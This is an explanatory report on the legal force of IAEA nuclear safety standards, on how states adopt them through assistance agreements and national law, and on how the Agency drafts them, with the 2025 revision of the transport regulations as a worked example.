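# IAEA nuclear safety standards: their legal force and how states adopt them

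## What the IAEA safety standards are and who uses them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation, based in Vienna, that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tries to keep nuclear material out of weapons. States set it up in 1957 under its own treaty, the IAEA Statute, so it is separate from the United Nations, although it reports to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. It had 181 member states in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The members meet in a General Conference, a smaller Board of Governors makes many decisions between meetings, and a Secretariat under a Director General does the daily work.

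As part of that work, the IAEA writes its safety standards, a published series of principles, requirements and guides for protecting people and the environment from radiation. The series contains more than 130 standards, according to the Russian nuclear regulator's account of a December 2025 meeting of the commission that oversees them (Rostechnadzor, 2025). The IAEA's online catalogue showed 266 publications in the series in September 2025, but that is a count of catalogue entries, not of standards in force.

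### Safety work and safeguards inspections

The Agency is best known for its inspectors, who verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These measures, called safeguards, do not cover safety. In 2024 the IAEA (2025) applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Tonhauser (2009), who then headed the Agency's treaty law section, explained in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* that the legal basis for safeguards lies mostly in agreements between the Agency and each state and in multilateral treaties. A safeguards inspector checks whether all the uranium is where the records put it, but not whether the emergency generators would start, so a badly run reactor can pass every safeguards inspection.

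The Agency has no comparable inspectorate for safety. It writes standards, helps states apply them, and sends review teams to states that ask for them. The best-known review of regulators is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, or IRRS, in which foreign regulators compare a country's regulatory system with the standards. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) records four IRRS missions and three follow-up missions in 2024. A separate service, which reviews how power plants operate, had carried out 227 missions in more than forty years. These totals are not strictly comparable with the number of safeguards inspections, because a review mission covers much more than a single inspection, but the gap gives a fair idea of how differently the two systems work.

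The standards reflect this division. The Agency's standard on power plant design does not cover the accounting and control of nuclear material. It states only that designers should make sure safety measures and accounting measures do not interfere with each other. The Agency has a separate set of recommendations for protection against theft and sabotage, which it calls nuclear security.

### Why licensing remains a national task

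The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), usually cited as SF-1, is the top document in the series and states that regulating safety is a national responsibility. The Statute lets the Agency write standards but gives it no power to license a reactor, order one to shut down or fine its operator. A licence is permission under a country's own law, and only that country's authorities can grant it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

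Under SF-1, the licensee, the organisation that holds the permission to run the plant, has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. The government has to pass the necessary laws and set up a regulatory body, the national authority that licenses and inspects nuclear installations. That body needs legal powers, competent staff and money, and it has to be independent of the companies it regulates and of anyone else who might put pressure on it. Nobody may build or start up a plant before showing the regulatory body that the proposed safety measures are adequate. The IAEA has no role in these decisions. It acknowledges that radiation risks can cross borders, but it calls for cooperation between states and does not suggest an international regulator above them.

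Such a system works only as well as its national regulators, whose quality varies. The IAEA keeps a database on the regulation of radiation safety, which covers hospitals and factories as well as reactors. Of the 112 member states with a published profile there, 88 complied with the standards to a level the Agency rates as satisfactory or better. The other 24 did not, and some members have no published profile. Review teams still find regulatory bodies that need more independence and capacity.

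### Three tiers, and what "shall" and "should" mean

The series has three tiers. The top tier, the Safety Fundamentals, currently has one document, SF-1. The middle tier, the Safety Requirements, sets out what governments, regulators and operators have to do, typically using the verb "shall". The Board of Governors approves the documents in these two tiers. The bottom tier, the Safety Guides, recommends ways of meeting the requirements, using the verb "should". The Director General issues these guides.

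"General" documents apply to all kinds of facilities and activities, and "specific" ones to a particular kind. GSR and SSR stand for General and Specific Safety Requirements, and GSG and SSG for the corresponding guides. Most of the series consists of guides, according to a list of the valid standards by GRS (2024), a German nuclear safety organisation. Their subjects include volcanic hazards near nuclear sites, radon in homes, stray radioactive sources in scrap metal, the use of radiation in oil-well surveys and the training of plant staff. Some remain valid for many years. A guide from March 2002, on how radioactive material spreads through air and water around a plant, was still on the GRS list in May 2024, and the oversight commission approved the draft of its successor only in December 2025.

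The word "shall" shows how much weight a sentence carries within the series, but does not make it law. A requirement binds an operator only if the operator's country has adopted it or the Agency is assisting the activity. The difference between "shall" in the requirements and "should" in the guides starts to matter once a regulator has decided to use the standards. An operator then has to meet the requirement, but may depart from the guide if it can show that another method works as well.

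Emergency power is a good example of how the tiers work. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most plants need electricity to pump the water that removes this heat. When the 2011 tsunami knocked out the power supplies at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, three reactor cores melted.

Principle 8 of SF-1 calls for all practical efforts to prevent accidents and limit their effects, chiefly through "defence in depth", meaning several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails the next is still available. SF-1 does not discuss electrical supply.

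The middle tier turns this into engineering requirements. The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* distinguishes five levels of defence. The first is sound design and construction, which should prevent faults. The second detects and controls any faults that occur, and if that fails, the third uses safety systems to protect the reactor core. The fourth limits the damage from a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response on and off the site. Under Requirement 68, the design shall include an emergency power supply for when the outside grid is lost, and an alternate source for accidents more severe than those the plant's basic safety systems are meant to handle.

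*SSG-34 Design of Electrical Power Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, an IAEA Safety Guide, covers how to build such a supply. It recommends characteristics for a plant's electrical systems and a process for developing them. The IAEA issued it in 2016 to replace a 2004 guide, in particular because Requirement 68 had changed. A change to a requirement can thus lead to a revised guide, and a country that copied the old guide into its own rules has to decide whether to update them.

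### Five documents that recur

SF-1 replaced three older sets of principles, on nuclear installations, radioactive waste and radiation protection, which were compatible but differently worded. Eight other organisations, including the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, sponsor it jointly with the IAEA. The IAEA wrote it for senior officials who may not be specialists. It is short, with one objective and ten principles that range from the licensee's responsibility to the protection of future generations. It requires operators to keep doses within set limits and, even below those limits, as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA).

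GSR Part 1 covers the governmental, legal and regulatory framework. It expands on Principle 2 of SF-1, on the role of government, and sets out what a state's laws and regulatory body have to provide, including independence from the industry. *GSG-12 Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* is one of the guides that give practical detail.

GSR Part 3, published in 2014, is the basic standard on radiation protection, and many people still call it the Basic Safety Standards. It contains 52 requirements and has eight sponsoring organisations, according to Tokai University's training slides, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2025). *IAEA Safety Standards*, by Colgan, Delattre and Pinak, describes it as applying to all facilities and activities, to workers, patients, the public and the environment, and to both natural and artificial radioactivity.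 Even countries without reactors have X-ray machines, so GSR Part 3 concerns practically every state.

SSR-2/1 sets the requirements for nuclear power plant design. The Agency expects it to be used mainly for land-based plants with water-cooled reactors, but allows its use for other types "with judgement". The Agency also accepts that it might not be practicable to apply every requirement to plants already running or under construction. It expects those plants to be compared with the current standard, for instance during a periodic safety review, and improved where reasonably practicable. This gives the national regulator considerable discretion in deciding what is reasonable.

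SSR-6 contains the regulations for transporting radioactive material by land, water and air. The current edition, SSR-6 (Rev. 2), came out in December 2025. The revision formally began in November 2021, according to WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), an article by the transport industry's association. SSR-6 is written as regulations, ready for use, and it influences daily practice much more than its place in the middle tier would suggest.

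### Treaties, standards and codes of conduct

States also deal with nuclear safety through treaties and codes of conduct, which differ from standards in what a state does when it accepts each.

A treaty binds the states that formally consent to it. When states negotiate one under the Agency's auspices, legal and technical experts draft the text, the Board of Governors endorses it, and a diplomatic conference adopts it. The main treaty on power plants is the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, whose parties report on the safety of their plants and review one another's reports. A code of conduct also starts with a working group of experts from member states, but states do not ratify it. A government that supports a code makes a political commitment, which creates no legal duty. The Agency has two codes in this field, one on radioactive sources like those hospitals and industry use and the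 other on research reactors.

States do not sign the safety standards that the IAEA publishes. Each member state decides whether to write any part of them into its own law. Tonhauser noted that in 2009 lawyers took no part in preparing the standards.

In practice the categories overlap. The safety treaties and codes draw on the technical standards, and a treaty can make a standard binding by incorporating it, as has happened with transport. A list of legal instruments on the IAEA website puts GSR Part 1, GSR Part 3 and the transport regulations under the same heading as the safety conventions, while the treaties on safeguards and non-proliferation are under a separate heading.

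Tonhauser thought that non-binding instruments were sometimes more successful than binding ones. Between 2003, when the General Conference adopted the code on radioactive sources, and early 2009, 94 states committed themselves to the code, while only ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The comparison is skewed in the code's favour because the Convention dates from 1994, and many states had joined it before 2003. The Convention also concerns power plants, which only about thirty countries have, whereas radioactive sources are nearly everywhere. The figures do support the more modest point that a government will often endorse a text publicly when it has no legal duty to do so.

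### The users

The main users of the standards are regulatory bodies and other national authorities, according to the IAEA's web overview, *Safety standards*. They take text from the standards for their own rules and check their existing rules against them. Countries with large nuclear industries use the standards too. An IRRS mission that reviewed China's system advised better procedures for keeping Chinese rules, guides and standards in line with the latest IAEA standards, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

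Operators mostly encounter the standards indirectly, through the licence conditions and regulations that their regulator has based on them. They also use the standards directly, for example to compare an ageing plant with current design requirements.

Vendors, the companies that design and sell reactors, have a commercial interest in the standards because they want to offer much the same design in several countries. When GE Vernova submitted a preliminary safety report on its BWRX-300 reactor for assessment in the United Kingdom, its chapter on electrical systems broadly followed SSG-61, the IAEA guide to the format and content of such reports. The company chose this format even though Britain has a long-established regulator with its own way of assessing designs. Banks and export credit agencies that lend money for reactors can seldom judge a design themselves, but they can compare a project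 with a standard that neither the buyer nor the seller wrote.

The last user is the Agency itself, which must apply the standards to its own operations and uses them to assess states in its reviews. For example, it has reviewed Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi site into the sea. For the fourth review since the release began, the Agency sent its own staff and seven international experts, including one each from China and South Korea, two countries where the release had met strong opposition. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reported that the team found nothing that failed to comply with the standards.

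## Deciding whether a standard binds a state

Whether an IAEA safety standard binds a state depends mostly on how the state obtained the reactor, fuel or radiation source. If it came through the Agency, the state has normally signed an agreement to apply the Agency's standards to it. If the state bought it commercially, the standards are only advice unless a treaty or the state's own law gives them more force. This rule comes from Article III.A.6 of the Agency's Statute.

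### The four situations in Article III.A.6

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA Statute authorises the Agency to write or adopt safety standards and "to provide for the application of these standards" in four situations.

One is the Agency's own operations, such as its laboratories. This needs no state's consent, because the Agency is regulating itself.

An operation counts as assisted if it uses materials, services, equipment, facilities or information that the Agency supplies, or that somebody else supplies at the Agency's request or under its control or supervision. A reactor can therefore count as assisted even if it goes straight from a manufacturer in one country to a university in another.

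The other two situations depend on a request. States that have an arrangement with each other, such as a reactor sale between two governments, can ask the Agency to apply its standards to that arrangement. A single state can also ask the Agency to apply them to any of its own nuclear activities. Only that state can make this request, so a government worried about an old reactor just across the border cannot use it to bring the reactor under the standards.

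The article gives the Agency a task but does not itself impose any duty on states. A state takes on a duty to follow the standards by signing an agreement with the Agency, so in practice a lawyer looks for that agreement first.

*The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), also known as INFCIRC/18, contains the Board of Governors' rules for putting the article into practice. It defines an "assisted operation" as one that receives help under an agreement between the state and the Agency. Without that limit, the word "information", taken literally, would make any plant whose engineers had read an IAEA manual an assisted operation. The Board also excluded work with very small amounts of radioactivity, and any case where, in its opinion, the help would not substantially assist in building or running a device that produces radiation.

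### Inspection and remedies under Articles XI and XII

Article XI covers Agency projects, in which a member asks for help obtaining nuclear material, equipment or facilities. Before approving a project, the Board must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. The Agency and the state then sign an agreement, which must make the project subject to the relevant parts of Article XII.

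Article XII is headed "Agency safeguards", but it also covers safety. Where relevant to an assisted project, the Agency may check that a reactor's design meets the applicable safety standards, prescribe safety measures, and call for operating records and progress reports. It may also send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to see. On paper, assisted projects therefore have an international safety inspectorate, which the rest of the nuclear industry lacks.

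If the inspectors find that a state is not complying, they report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. Under Article XIX, the General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it.

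These articles provide for no fines and no compensation for people who are harmed. Apart from publicity and suspension, the Board can only take back what the Agency gave or arranged, which does not affect a state that received nothing.

### How the duty gets into a contract

The 1960 rules turned these articles into terms that the Agency could write into agreements. A state could keep its own safety standards if the Agency found them consistent with its own and equally effective. Otherwise it had to comply with the Agency's basic standards and specialised regulations, and "endeavour to ensure" the conditions recommended in its codes of practice. So even an assisted state was bound more firmly by the standards and regulations than by the codes. It had to report overexposures and radioactive waste every year, and any major incident within 48 hours. The Agency could inspect the more hazardous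 operations up to twice a year, and more often after a major incident or on the Board's instructions. The state remained solely responsible for safety measures.

In a typical early case, an IAEA assistance agreement with Hong Kong from the 1960s or later obliged the government to apply "all pertinent Agency safety standards" and to submit the reports that INFCIRC/18 required.

The IAEA revised the rules in 1976, according to its online record. Since then, two main types of agreement have cited the new version, INFCIRC/18/Rev.1.

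Reactors and their fuel usually come under a project and supply agreement, with the supplying country as a third party. The IAEA's *Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Finland*, from the Agency's early years, contains two contracts, a supply agreement with Finland and the United States and a project agreement with Finland alone. The IAEA's *Project and Supply Agreement* (1996), for a small research reactor that Nigeria obtained from China, combines the two.

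When the IAEA provides experts, training or ordinary equipment, it uses a standard agreement, the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*. In Article II, the government undertakes to apply the IAEA's standards to "the operations making use of the technical assistance". The agreement covers all later assistance of this kind, so the parties don't have to negotiate safety terms for each shipment.

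When Grenada joined on 28 November 2024, 146 states had a technical assistance agreement with the IAEA (IAEA, 2024). They include China, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States, Russia, France, Japan, Canada, India, Germany or the United Kingdom. Donors have little reason to sign, since the agreement is a condition for receiving assistance. The contractual duty to apply the standards therefore falls mainly on countries that receive help, and does not cover several of the largest nuclear industries. Even China's agreement covers only the operations that receive assistance, not its power reactors in general.

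### Which edition applies

Standards change over the forty years that a research reactor may run. The standard technical assistance agreement therefore applies them "as they may be revised from time to time", so a government that signs it also accepts future editions.

Nigeria's reactor agreement names the 1994 edition of the basic radiation standards and the 1985 transport regulations, as amended in 1990, and applies both with any later revisions. For reactor design and operation, it refers to the 1992 editions of two codes and to "other relevant IAEA Safety Standards". The parties can change the standards and measures in the annex by mutual consent.

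The most natural reading is that new editions of the basic standards and the transport regulations apply automatically, and that both sides must agree on other changes to the annex. A state could argue that the paragraph on mutual consent covers new editions too, but this argument looks weak because it would make the phrase "as they may be revised" almost redundant. The argument is stronger for the reactor codes, because that phrase is not attached to them, though the Agency could reply that a newer code is one of the "other relevant" standards.

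The automatic rule matters because these agreements can last for decades. Jamaica's first reactor agreement, signed in 1984, ended only in September 2015, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 25 January*. Its replacement names the 2012 edition of the transport regulations "as they may be revised". If Jamaica ever ships the reactor's used fuel abroad, it will have to follow, as far as possible, the edition in force at the time. The current edition dates from December 2025.

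### Five cases

The first part of Article III.A.6 binds the IAEA to the standards in its own operations, so they apply if a technician in one of its laboratories receives too high a dose. The Board confirmed this in June 1962, when it authorised the Director General to apply the first basic standards to Agency and Agency-assisted operations and to invite governments to base their national rules on them, according to the IAEA's *Basic Safety Standards for Radiation Protection* (1962). Article XII.B requires the Agency's inspectors to examine its own operations and the Agency to correct any failing "forthwith". The Agency therefore regulates itself, with the Board supervising the Director General, and the Statute provides for no outside regulator.

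The safety standards most clearly bind a state when it obtains a research reactor through an Agency project. The *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Jamaica* (2014), to which the United States is also a party, transfers title to about nine kilograms of low-enriched uranium from the United States, through the IAEA, to Jamaica for a small reactor at the University of the West Indies in Kingston. Article V and an annex make the safety standards part of the contract. Jamaica had to submit a detailed safety analysis at least thirty days before any fuel arrived. The Agency acts much like a licensing authority under these terms, since operations could start only with its consent and substantial changes to the procedures also require it.

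If Jamaica broke these terms, Article XII.C would apply, because the agreement extends that article to non-compliance with any provision of the agreement. The Board could also put a safety decision into effect at once, before the parties settled their dispute. Jamaica's agreement provides only for consultation to settle disputes, whereas Nigeria's allows any party to go to arbitration.

Whether the standards bind a state that receives a donated radiotherapy source depends on how the source is donated. If a foreign government gives a hospital a cobalt machine through the Agency's technical cooperation programme, the receiving state has to apply the standards under Article II of its technical assistance agreement. This is true even if the Agency did not pay, because the IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules to Govern the Provision of Technical Assistance* (1979) set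 the same conditions whatever the source of the funds or gifts, including when the Agency is only an intermediary. Once the machine clears customs, the receiving government owns it and bears all liability for its use, storage and disposal. Either side can take a dispute to three arbitrators. The standard agreement does not contain the clause on Article XII.C that the reactor agreements have, so the Agency's practical leverage is probably its control over further help. If the donor sends the machine directly to the hospital instead, Article III.A.6 does not apply, and patients' protection depends entirely on national law and the national regulator.

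A power reactor that a utility buys commercially is also outside Article III.A.6, unless the governments involved ask the Agency to apply its standards. Agency training for some of the country's inspectors doesn't change this, because the standards then apply only to the training, not to everything the inspectors later regulate. Substantial Agency help with the plant itself could change it. Otherwise, any binding force comes chiefly from the country's own law and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In their *Principles of Conduct* (2013), a voluntary code, reactor exporters undertake to offer plants designed in accordance with the IAEA Safety Requirements, with "due consideration" for the guides. A buyer can make this undertaking enforceable against the vendor by writing it into the sales contract. The national regulator can also refuse or withdraw the licence.

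A state may also ask the Agency to apply the standards to the state's own activities. The request alone does not bind it. Under the 1960 rules, the Agency and the state had to make an agreement setting the standards and safety measures, which were to be as consistent as possible with those for Agency projects. The Board considered that Article XII would then give the Agency its usual rights so far as they were relevant. The main sanctions would still be weak, because there might be no assistance to suspend and no equipment to return, so a state that wanted to bind itself firmly would need to put stronger remedies in the agreement. A state that invites a review mission agrees only to be reviewed, and the mission's recommendations do not bind it, as Tonhauser noted.

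### The remedies in practice

The best-known use of Article XII.C, the Board's reporting of Iran to the Security Council in 2006, concerned safeguards, not safety. It is harder to establish whether the Agency has ever applied the same remedies to a safety failing, partly because it has less visible options. It can withhold its consent until the safety analysis is good enough, or delay a delivery. Neither step requires a finding of non-compliance, and outsiders might see only that the project is late.

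Taking fuel back later is much harder. In December 2018, China took back more than a kilogram of highly enriched uranium from Nigeria's reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Nigerian research reactor operator committed to safety*. This was not a penalty but part of a planned change to low-enriched fuel, with help from the IAEA and the United States. A further IAEA agreement with Nigeria and China, in force since September 2018, covered the new fuel. The operation would probably have gone less smoothly if Nigeria had opposed it.

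Inspection has also become less strict than the Statute would allow, and the Agency now relies largely on cooperation even where the standards bind. Its agreements with Nigeria and Jamaica say it may send safety missions "in agreement with" the state, to give advice and assistance. Special missions are possible in circumstances that INFCIRC/18/Rev.1 specifies, but the agreements' articles on inspectors refer back to each country's safeguards agreement, which is about nuclear material. The IAEA team that reviewed the safety of Nigeria's reactor in 2019 used a peer review service that states have to request.

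### Standards as evidence in court

A standard that does not bind a state may still count against it. International law requires states to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm to other countries. A state breaches this duty by taking too little care, not merely because an accident happened, so a court needs a way to decide how much care was enough.

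The International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, that a state must have suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. A year later, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that measures that were once sufficient may become insufficient as knowledge advances. Neither case was about nuclear safety, but the same reasoning could apply to it. After an accident caused by a loss of power, a neighbouring country could point to the IAEA requirement for an alternate power supply and ask why the regulator had not insisted on one.

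A state that had not followed a standard could argue that it had achieved the same protection in another way, or that the plant predated the requirement, a difficulty the Agency acknowledges. Compliance would not be a complete defence either, because a state could copy every standard into its regulations and then never inspect its plants.

National courts face a similar question when they review a reactor licence. Japan's Supreme Court held in a 1992 case about the Ikata plant that judges should ask whether the safety criteria, or the regulator's use of them, were unreasonable in light of current science and technology. This test gives opponents a reason to look for benchmarks outside Japan. In later litigation over Ikata, plaintiffs submitted the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, a Safety Guide, as an exhibit. The exhibit shows that the plaintiffs thought the guide might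 help them, but not that a judge gave it any weight. A guide is also weaker evidence than a requirement because it contains only recommendations.

Exporting governments also consider the standards when deciding whether to supply sensitive technology. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, set conditions for certain sensitive transfers, including that the recipient "has committed to IAEA safety standards", according to the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1* (2011). A country can lawfully decline to make this commitment, but it may not receive the technology if it does.

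### Whether "non-binding" is the right word

Lawyers agree on most of this but describe it differently. ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames, who all worked for the IAEA when they wrote *International law and nuclear energy* (1995), called the standards "mandatory" for work that the IAEA assists and "recommendatory" for everything else. They contrasted this with the standards of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which are mandatory. They also wrote that the international community was "not yet willing" to make the power plant standards binding, which suggests that they thought it might become willing later.

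Fourteen years later, Tonhauser started from the opposite premise, that the standards are "not legally binding on Member States", and added that some become binding when states include them in an agreement. The practical result is nearly the same, but in his account the binding force comes only from the agreement.

Tonhauser described the standards as binding on the Agency, both for its own operations and for those it assists. According to the IAEA's SF-1, they bind states in relation to assisted operations. Both can be right, because the Statute obliges the Agency to insist on the standards and the project agreement obliges the state to follow them. If an agreement left out the safety clause, the Agency would have failed in its duty under the Statute, but the state would not have broken any promise to apply the standards.

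Some international lawyers find "non-binding" too narrow a description. In a 1999 article on treaties and soft law (texts that states agree on without making them legally binding), Alan Boyle argued that such texts can supply the detail that general treaty duties lack. On this view, "non-binding" accurately describes an IAEA standard by itself but can mislead a government about its legal position, because a court may use the standard to decide whether the government has met a duty that does bind it.

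The argument is strong, but it can be taken too far. Governments can accept detailed technical texts partly because they are free to depart from them. If courts began to treat every "should" in a Safety Guide as a legal minimum, officials would have good reason to send lawyers to the drafting meetings to argue for weaker wording. It seems safer to treat a standard as evidence of what careful regulators do, so that a state can justify departing from it by showing that its own method works as well.

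## Writing and approving a standard

The IAEA writes its safety standards in 14 steps, which take at least two and a half years for a Safety Requirements document. Agency staff manage the drafting, but experts nominated by governments, many from national regulatory bodies, decide whether a draft goes forward. One procedure now covers the whole series. Different fields once had their own procedures, and their publications did not always fit together, according to IAEA training slides (2024).

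### From proposal to publication

A standard starts with a short proposal written by an Agency employee, the technical officer. The proposal explains why the series needs a new or revised text, what it would cover and which committees should review it. The committees and then the Commission on Safety Standards, a panel of senior experts that oversees the series, must approve the proposal before drafting starts.

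The technical officer then prepares a draft with outside experts, some of whom committee members suggest. The committees review it, and the Agency sends it to every member state. Governments normally have 120 days to consult at home and comment. In Britain, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, the nuclear regulator puts drafts on its website, reviews the comments and passes them on through its committee members.

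The technical officer lists every comment in a table, marks it as accepted, accepted with changes or rejected, and explains each rejection. The committees check these responses in a second review, and the Commission then decides whether to endorse the draft. If the Commission endorses it, the draft goes to the Board of Governors, or to the Director General if it is a guide.

The Agency's manual, the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), gives a minimum time for each step:

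| Steps | What happens | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Staff write and check the proposal | 1.5 months |
| 3–4 | Committees and Commission approve the proposal | 5.5 months |
| 5–6 | Staff and outside experts write the draft; staff check it | 3–13 months |
| 7 | Committees review the draft | 3 months |
| 8–9 | Member states comment; staff reply | 6–8 months |
| 10–11 | Staff and committees review the draft again | 4 months |
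| 12 | Editors prepare the text; Commission endorses it | 4 months |
| 13 | Board approves (not for guides) | 3.5 months |
| 14 | Agency publishes | 1 month |

These times add up to between 31 and 44 months for a requirements document.

The 2025 edition of the transport regulations, SSR-6 (Rev. 2), took 49 months from the call for proposals to publication. On 5 November 2021 the Agency sent a diplomatic note inviting governments to propose changes to the 2018 edition by 18 March 2022. The resulting draft, DS543, went out for comment in January 2024. The Agency had answered the comments by August, and the committees commented on the revised draft that autumn. The Commission's members checked the edited text in August 2025, and the Agency published it in December. Since the call for proposals came before the 14 steps began, most of the four years probably reflects the procedure itself rather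 than prolonged disputes.

Even the final check raised a question of substance. The Agency's editors had changed a rule about heat so that hot, sunny conditions applied "during testing" instead of "prior to the tests". Germany pointed out that a package has to spend a week at 38°C in simulated sunlight, until its temperature is steady, before it undergoes the tests. France and Japan objected too, and the Agency restored the old wording, according to the IAEA's *DS543 Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material, 2025 Edition* (2025).

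### Open committees and a selected Commission

Five committees deal with nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport and emergency preparedness (IAEA training overview, 2025). A sixth handles guidance on nuclear security. All six helped revise the transport regulations, according to GRS's *DS543*, a German web page that tracks the draft.

The Director General or a deputy originally chose the committee members for their technical competence. The Agency later invited all member states to nominate members, "to promote broader adherence to the safety standards", as Tonhauser put it. By 2009 the transport committee, TRANSSC, had more than 120 members and the others had about 35 each. The Commission remained a group of 28 selected experts. It meets twice a year, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*, and its tasks include keeping the standards consistent and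 settling questions that the committees refer to it.

Committee seats are open, but a country may be unable to afford to fill one because members or their organisations pay their own costs. The committees also work only in English. The Agency translates a requirements document into its other official languages only after the Commission has endorsed it, when the time for technical comments has passed. In autumn 2024, committee members from 12 countries sent comments on the revised transport draft. Other countries, including Australia and Russia, had commented earlier, but the number is still small for an organisation of about 180 states.

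Selecting members by competence might not solve this problem, because countries with large nuclear industries have more experts to choose from. It would also remove a government's right to appoint its own regulator as a member. A better criticism of the present system is that all governments have the same right to take part, but some have fewer resources to do so.

### Consensus, deadlines and late proposals

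The committees adopt standards by consensus. The comments on DS543 suggest that this requires broad support but does not give each state a veto.

One dispute concerned limits on how much of each radioactive substance may travel in a package that does not have to survive a severe accident. The Agency had recalculated these limits, known as A1 and A2 values, and proposed letting shippers use the old ones until the end of 2035. France thought ten years was too long. Britain wanted to allow the old limits only for packages that shippers had prepared by the end of 2025. Japan wrote that it could not accept the draft, because for ten years regulators would be unable to tell which limits a shipper had applied to packages that need no design approval.

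The Agency rejected all these comments. *Draft Safety Requirements*, the IAEA's table of comments from that autumn, states that the ten-year period "seems to have broad support within TRANSSC" and that inspectors could find the applicable limits in the shipper's documents. As Japan recalled it, the committee had accepted the idea, but "not with consensus". The published edition kept the ten-year period.

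The deadline for proposals also helped prevent delays. France asked for numbered "overarching" requirements like those in the rest of the series. The Agency replied that TRANSSC had already rejected this, that the March 2022 deadline had passed, and that rewriting the document would make it miss the timetable for the United Nations model rules on dangerous goods. French delegates objected that the procedure allowed new proposals at every step. Their objection had merit, because the manual states only that the Agency does not expect new comments in the second committee review. The IAEA's *Draft Safety Requirements DS543* (2024), the table of replies to member states, shows that the stricter rule came from a separate plan for the transport revision.

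This rule most affects countries that get involved late. In the autumn 2024 table, all eight comments from India, all three from Morocco and the only one from China were rejected, ten of the twelve at least partly because they were new. One of the Indian proposals would have required employers to show safety training records to the authorities on request, and it was rejected although nobody at that stage argued that it was a bad idea.

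Speed also affected how thoroughly the committees examined the new limits. In June 2024 the radiation and transport committees supported a joint working group to study whether the effects on member states justified the change. Their secretariats then agreed to write a paper on the issues before deciding whether to set up the group. Japan asked whether the committees should wait for the group's conclusions, and Argentina asked how much the new limits would change people's actual radiation doses. The Agency referred both countries to the paper. Waiting might have given states better grounds for accepting the limits, but it could have delayed hundreds of unrelated changes.

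### Precise limits and acceptable wording

The limits for medical substances were among the most contested. Canada and the United States asked the Agency to keep the old A2 values for six radioactive substances of interest for new cancer treatments, because much lower limits would make them harder to transport. Canada objected to the accident scenario behind the calculation, in which someone handles contaminated debris without gloves. The working group had assumed an outer skin layer 70 micrometres thick, but Canada argued that the layer averages 400 micrometres on the palm, enough to stop alpha particles before they reach the living tissue underneath.

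The working group's chair answered that international guidance used a skin thickness of 70 micrometres, that contamination could spread to the face or the back of the hand, and that emergency training differed around the world. The Agency rejected both countries' comments, adding that "there is no scientific justification for excluding certain radionuclides." The United States had accepted the method of calculation but objected that a hypothetical accident should not put lifesaving treatment at risk, and a better estimate of skin thickness would not settle that objection.

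France asked for the radiation at a package's surface to be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), as well as below the fixed limit of 2 millisieverts per hour. It noted that a member of the public exposed at that limit would reach the annual dose limit in half an hour. The Agency refused, replying, "The optimization principle is part of the radiation protection programme." Every shipper already needs such a programme, so ALARA remained in the regulations. A fixed limit is also easier to check at a border than a judgement about what was reasonable. France's wording, though, would have applied ALARA directly to each package.

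In paragraph 103, the Agency chose flexibility over precision by letting each government decide who must carry out certain duties. France argued that this defeats the purpose of an international regulation, since two countries along one route could give the same duty to different companies. The Agency kept the paragraph because the UN model rules contain the same provision.

The clearest example of dilution is the wording on the security of shipments. The draft used "shall" for measures to keep the material secure. Japan wanted "should", because states have discretion over security. The Agency avoids "should" in requirements, but it agreed that "shall" was inappropriate here and proposed "Measures are expected to be taken to ensure" instead. A regulator would struggle to tell from this wording whether the measures are compulsory.

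Many other changes made the text more exact. A new definition of naturally occurring radioactive material referred to the values in a table that listed several kinds of value. The United States complained that the draft "does not specify which Table 2 values should be held to", and the Agency accepted its correction. Germany, Japan and WNTI had noticed the same problem. Consensus can weaken a sentence, but reviewers can also find errors that the drafters missed.

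### How much influence industry had

WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's association, comments on drafts as an observer. If an observer's comment conflicts with a member state's during the main consultation, then under the manual, the state's comment takes precedence.

Pierre Malésys, a WNTI consultant, wrote after publication that the Agency had accepted a significant number of the association's proposals and none of the proposals from states or international organisations that WNTI thought inappropriate. WNTI published his remarks in an article celebrating its own work, so they need checking against the comments.

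The table supports his first statement. A comment from France confirms that new rules for packages of certain highly radioactive waste developed from a WNTI proposal. Malésys had raised the subject at an IAEA seminar in 1994, and he acknowledged that the final version was not WNTI's preferred option. France also quoted a draft meeting report in which the Agency based its ten-year transition partly on comments from Canada and WNTI.

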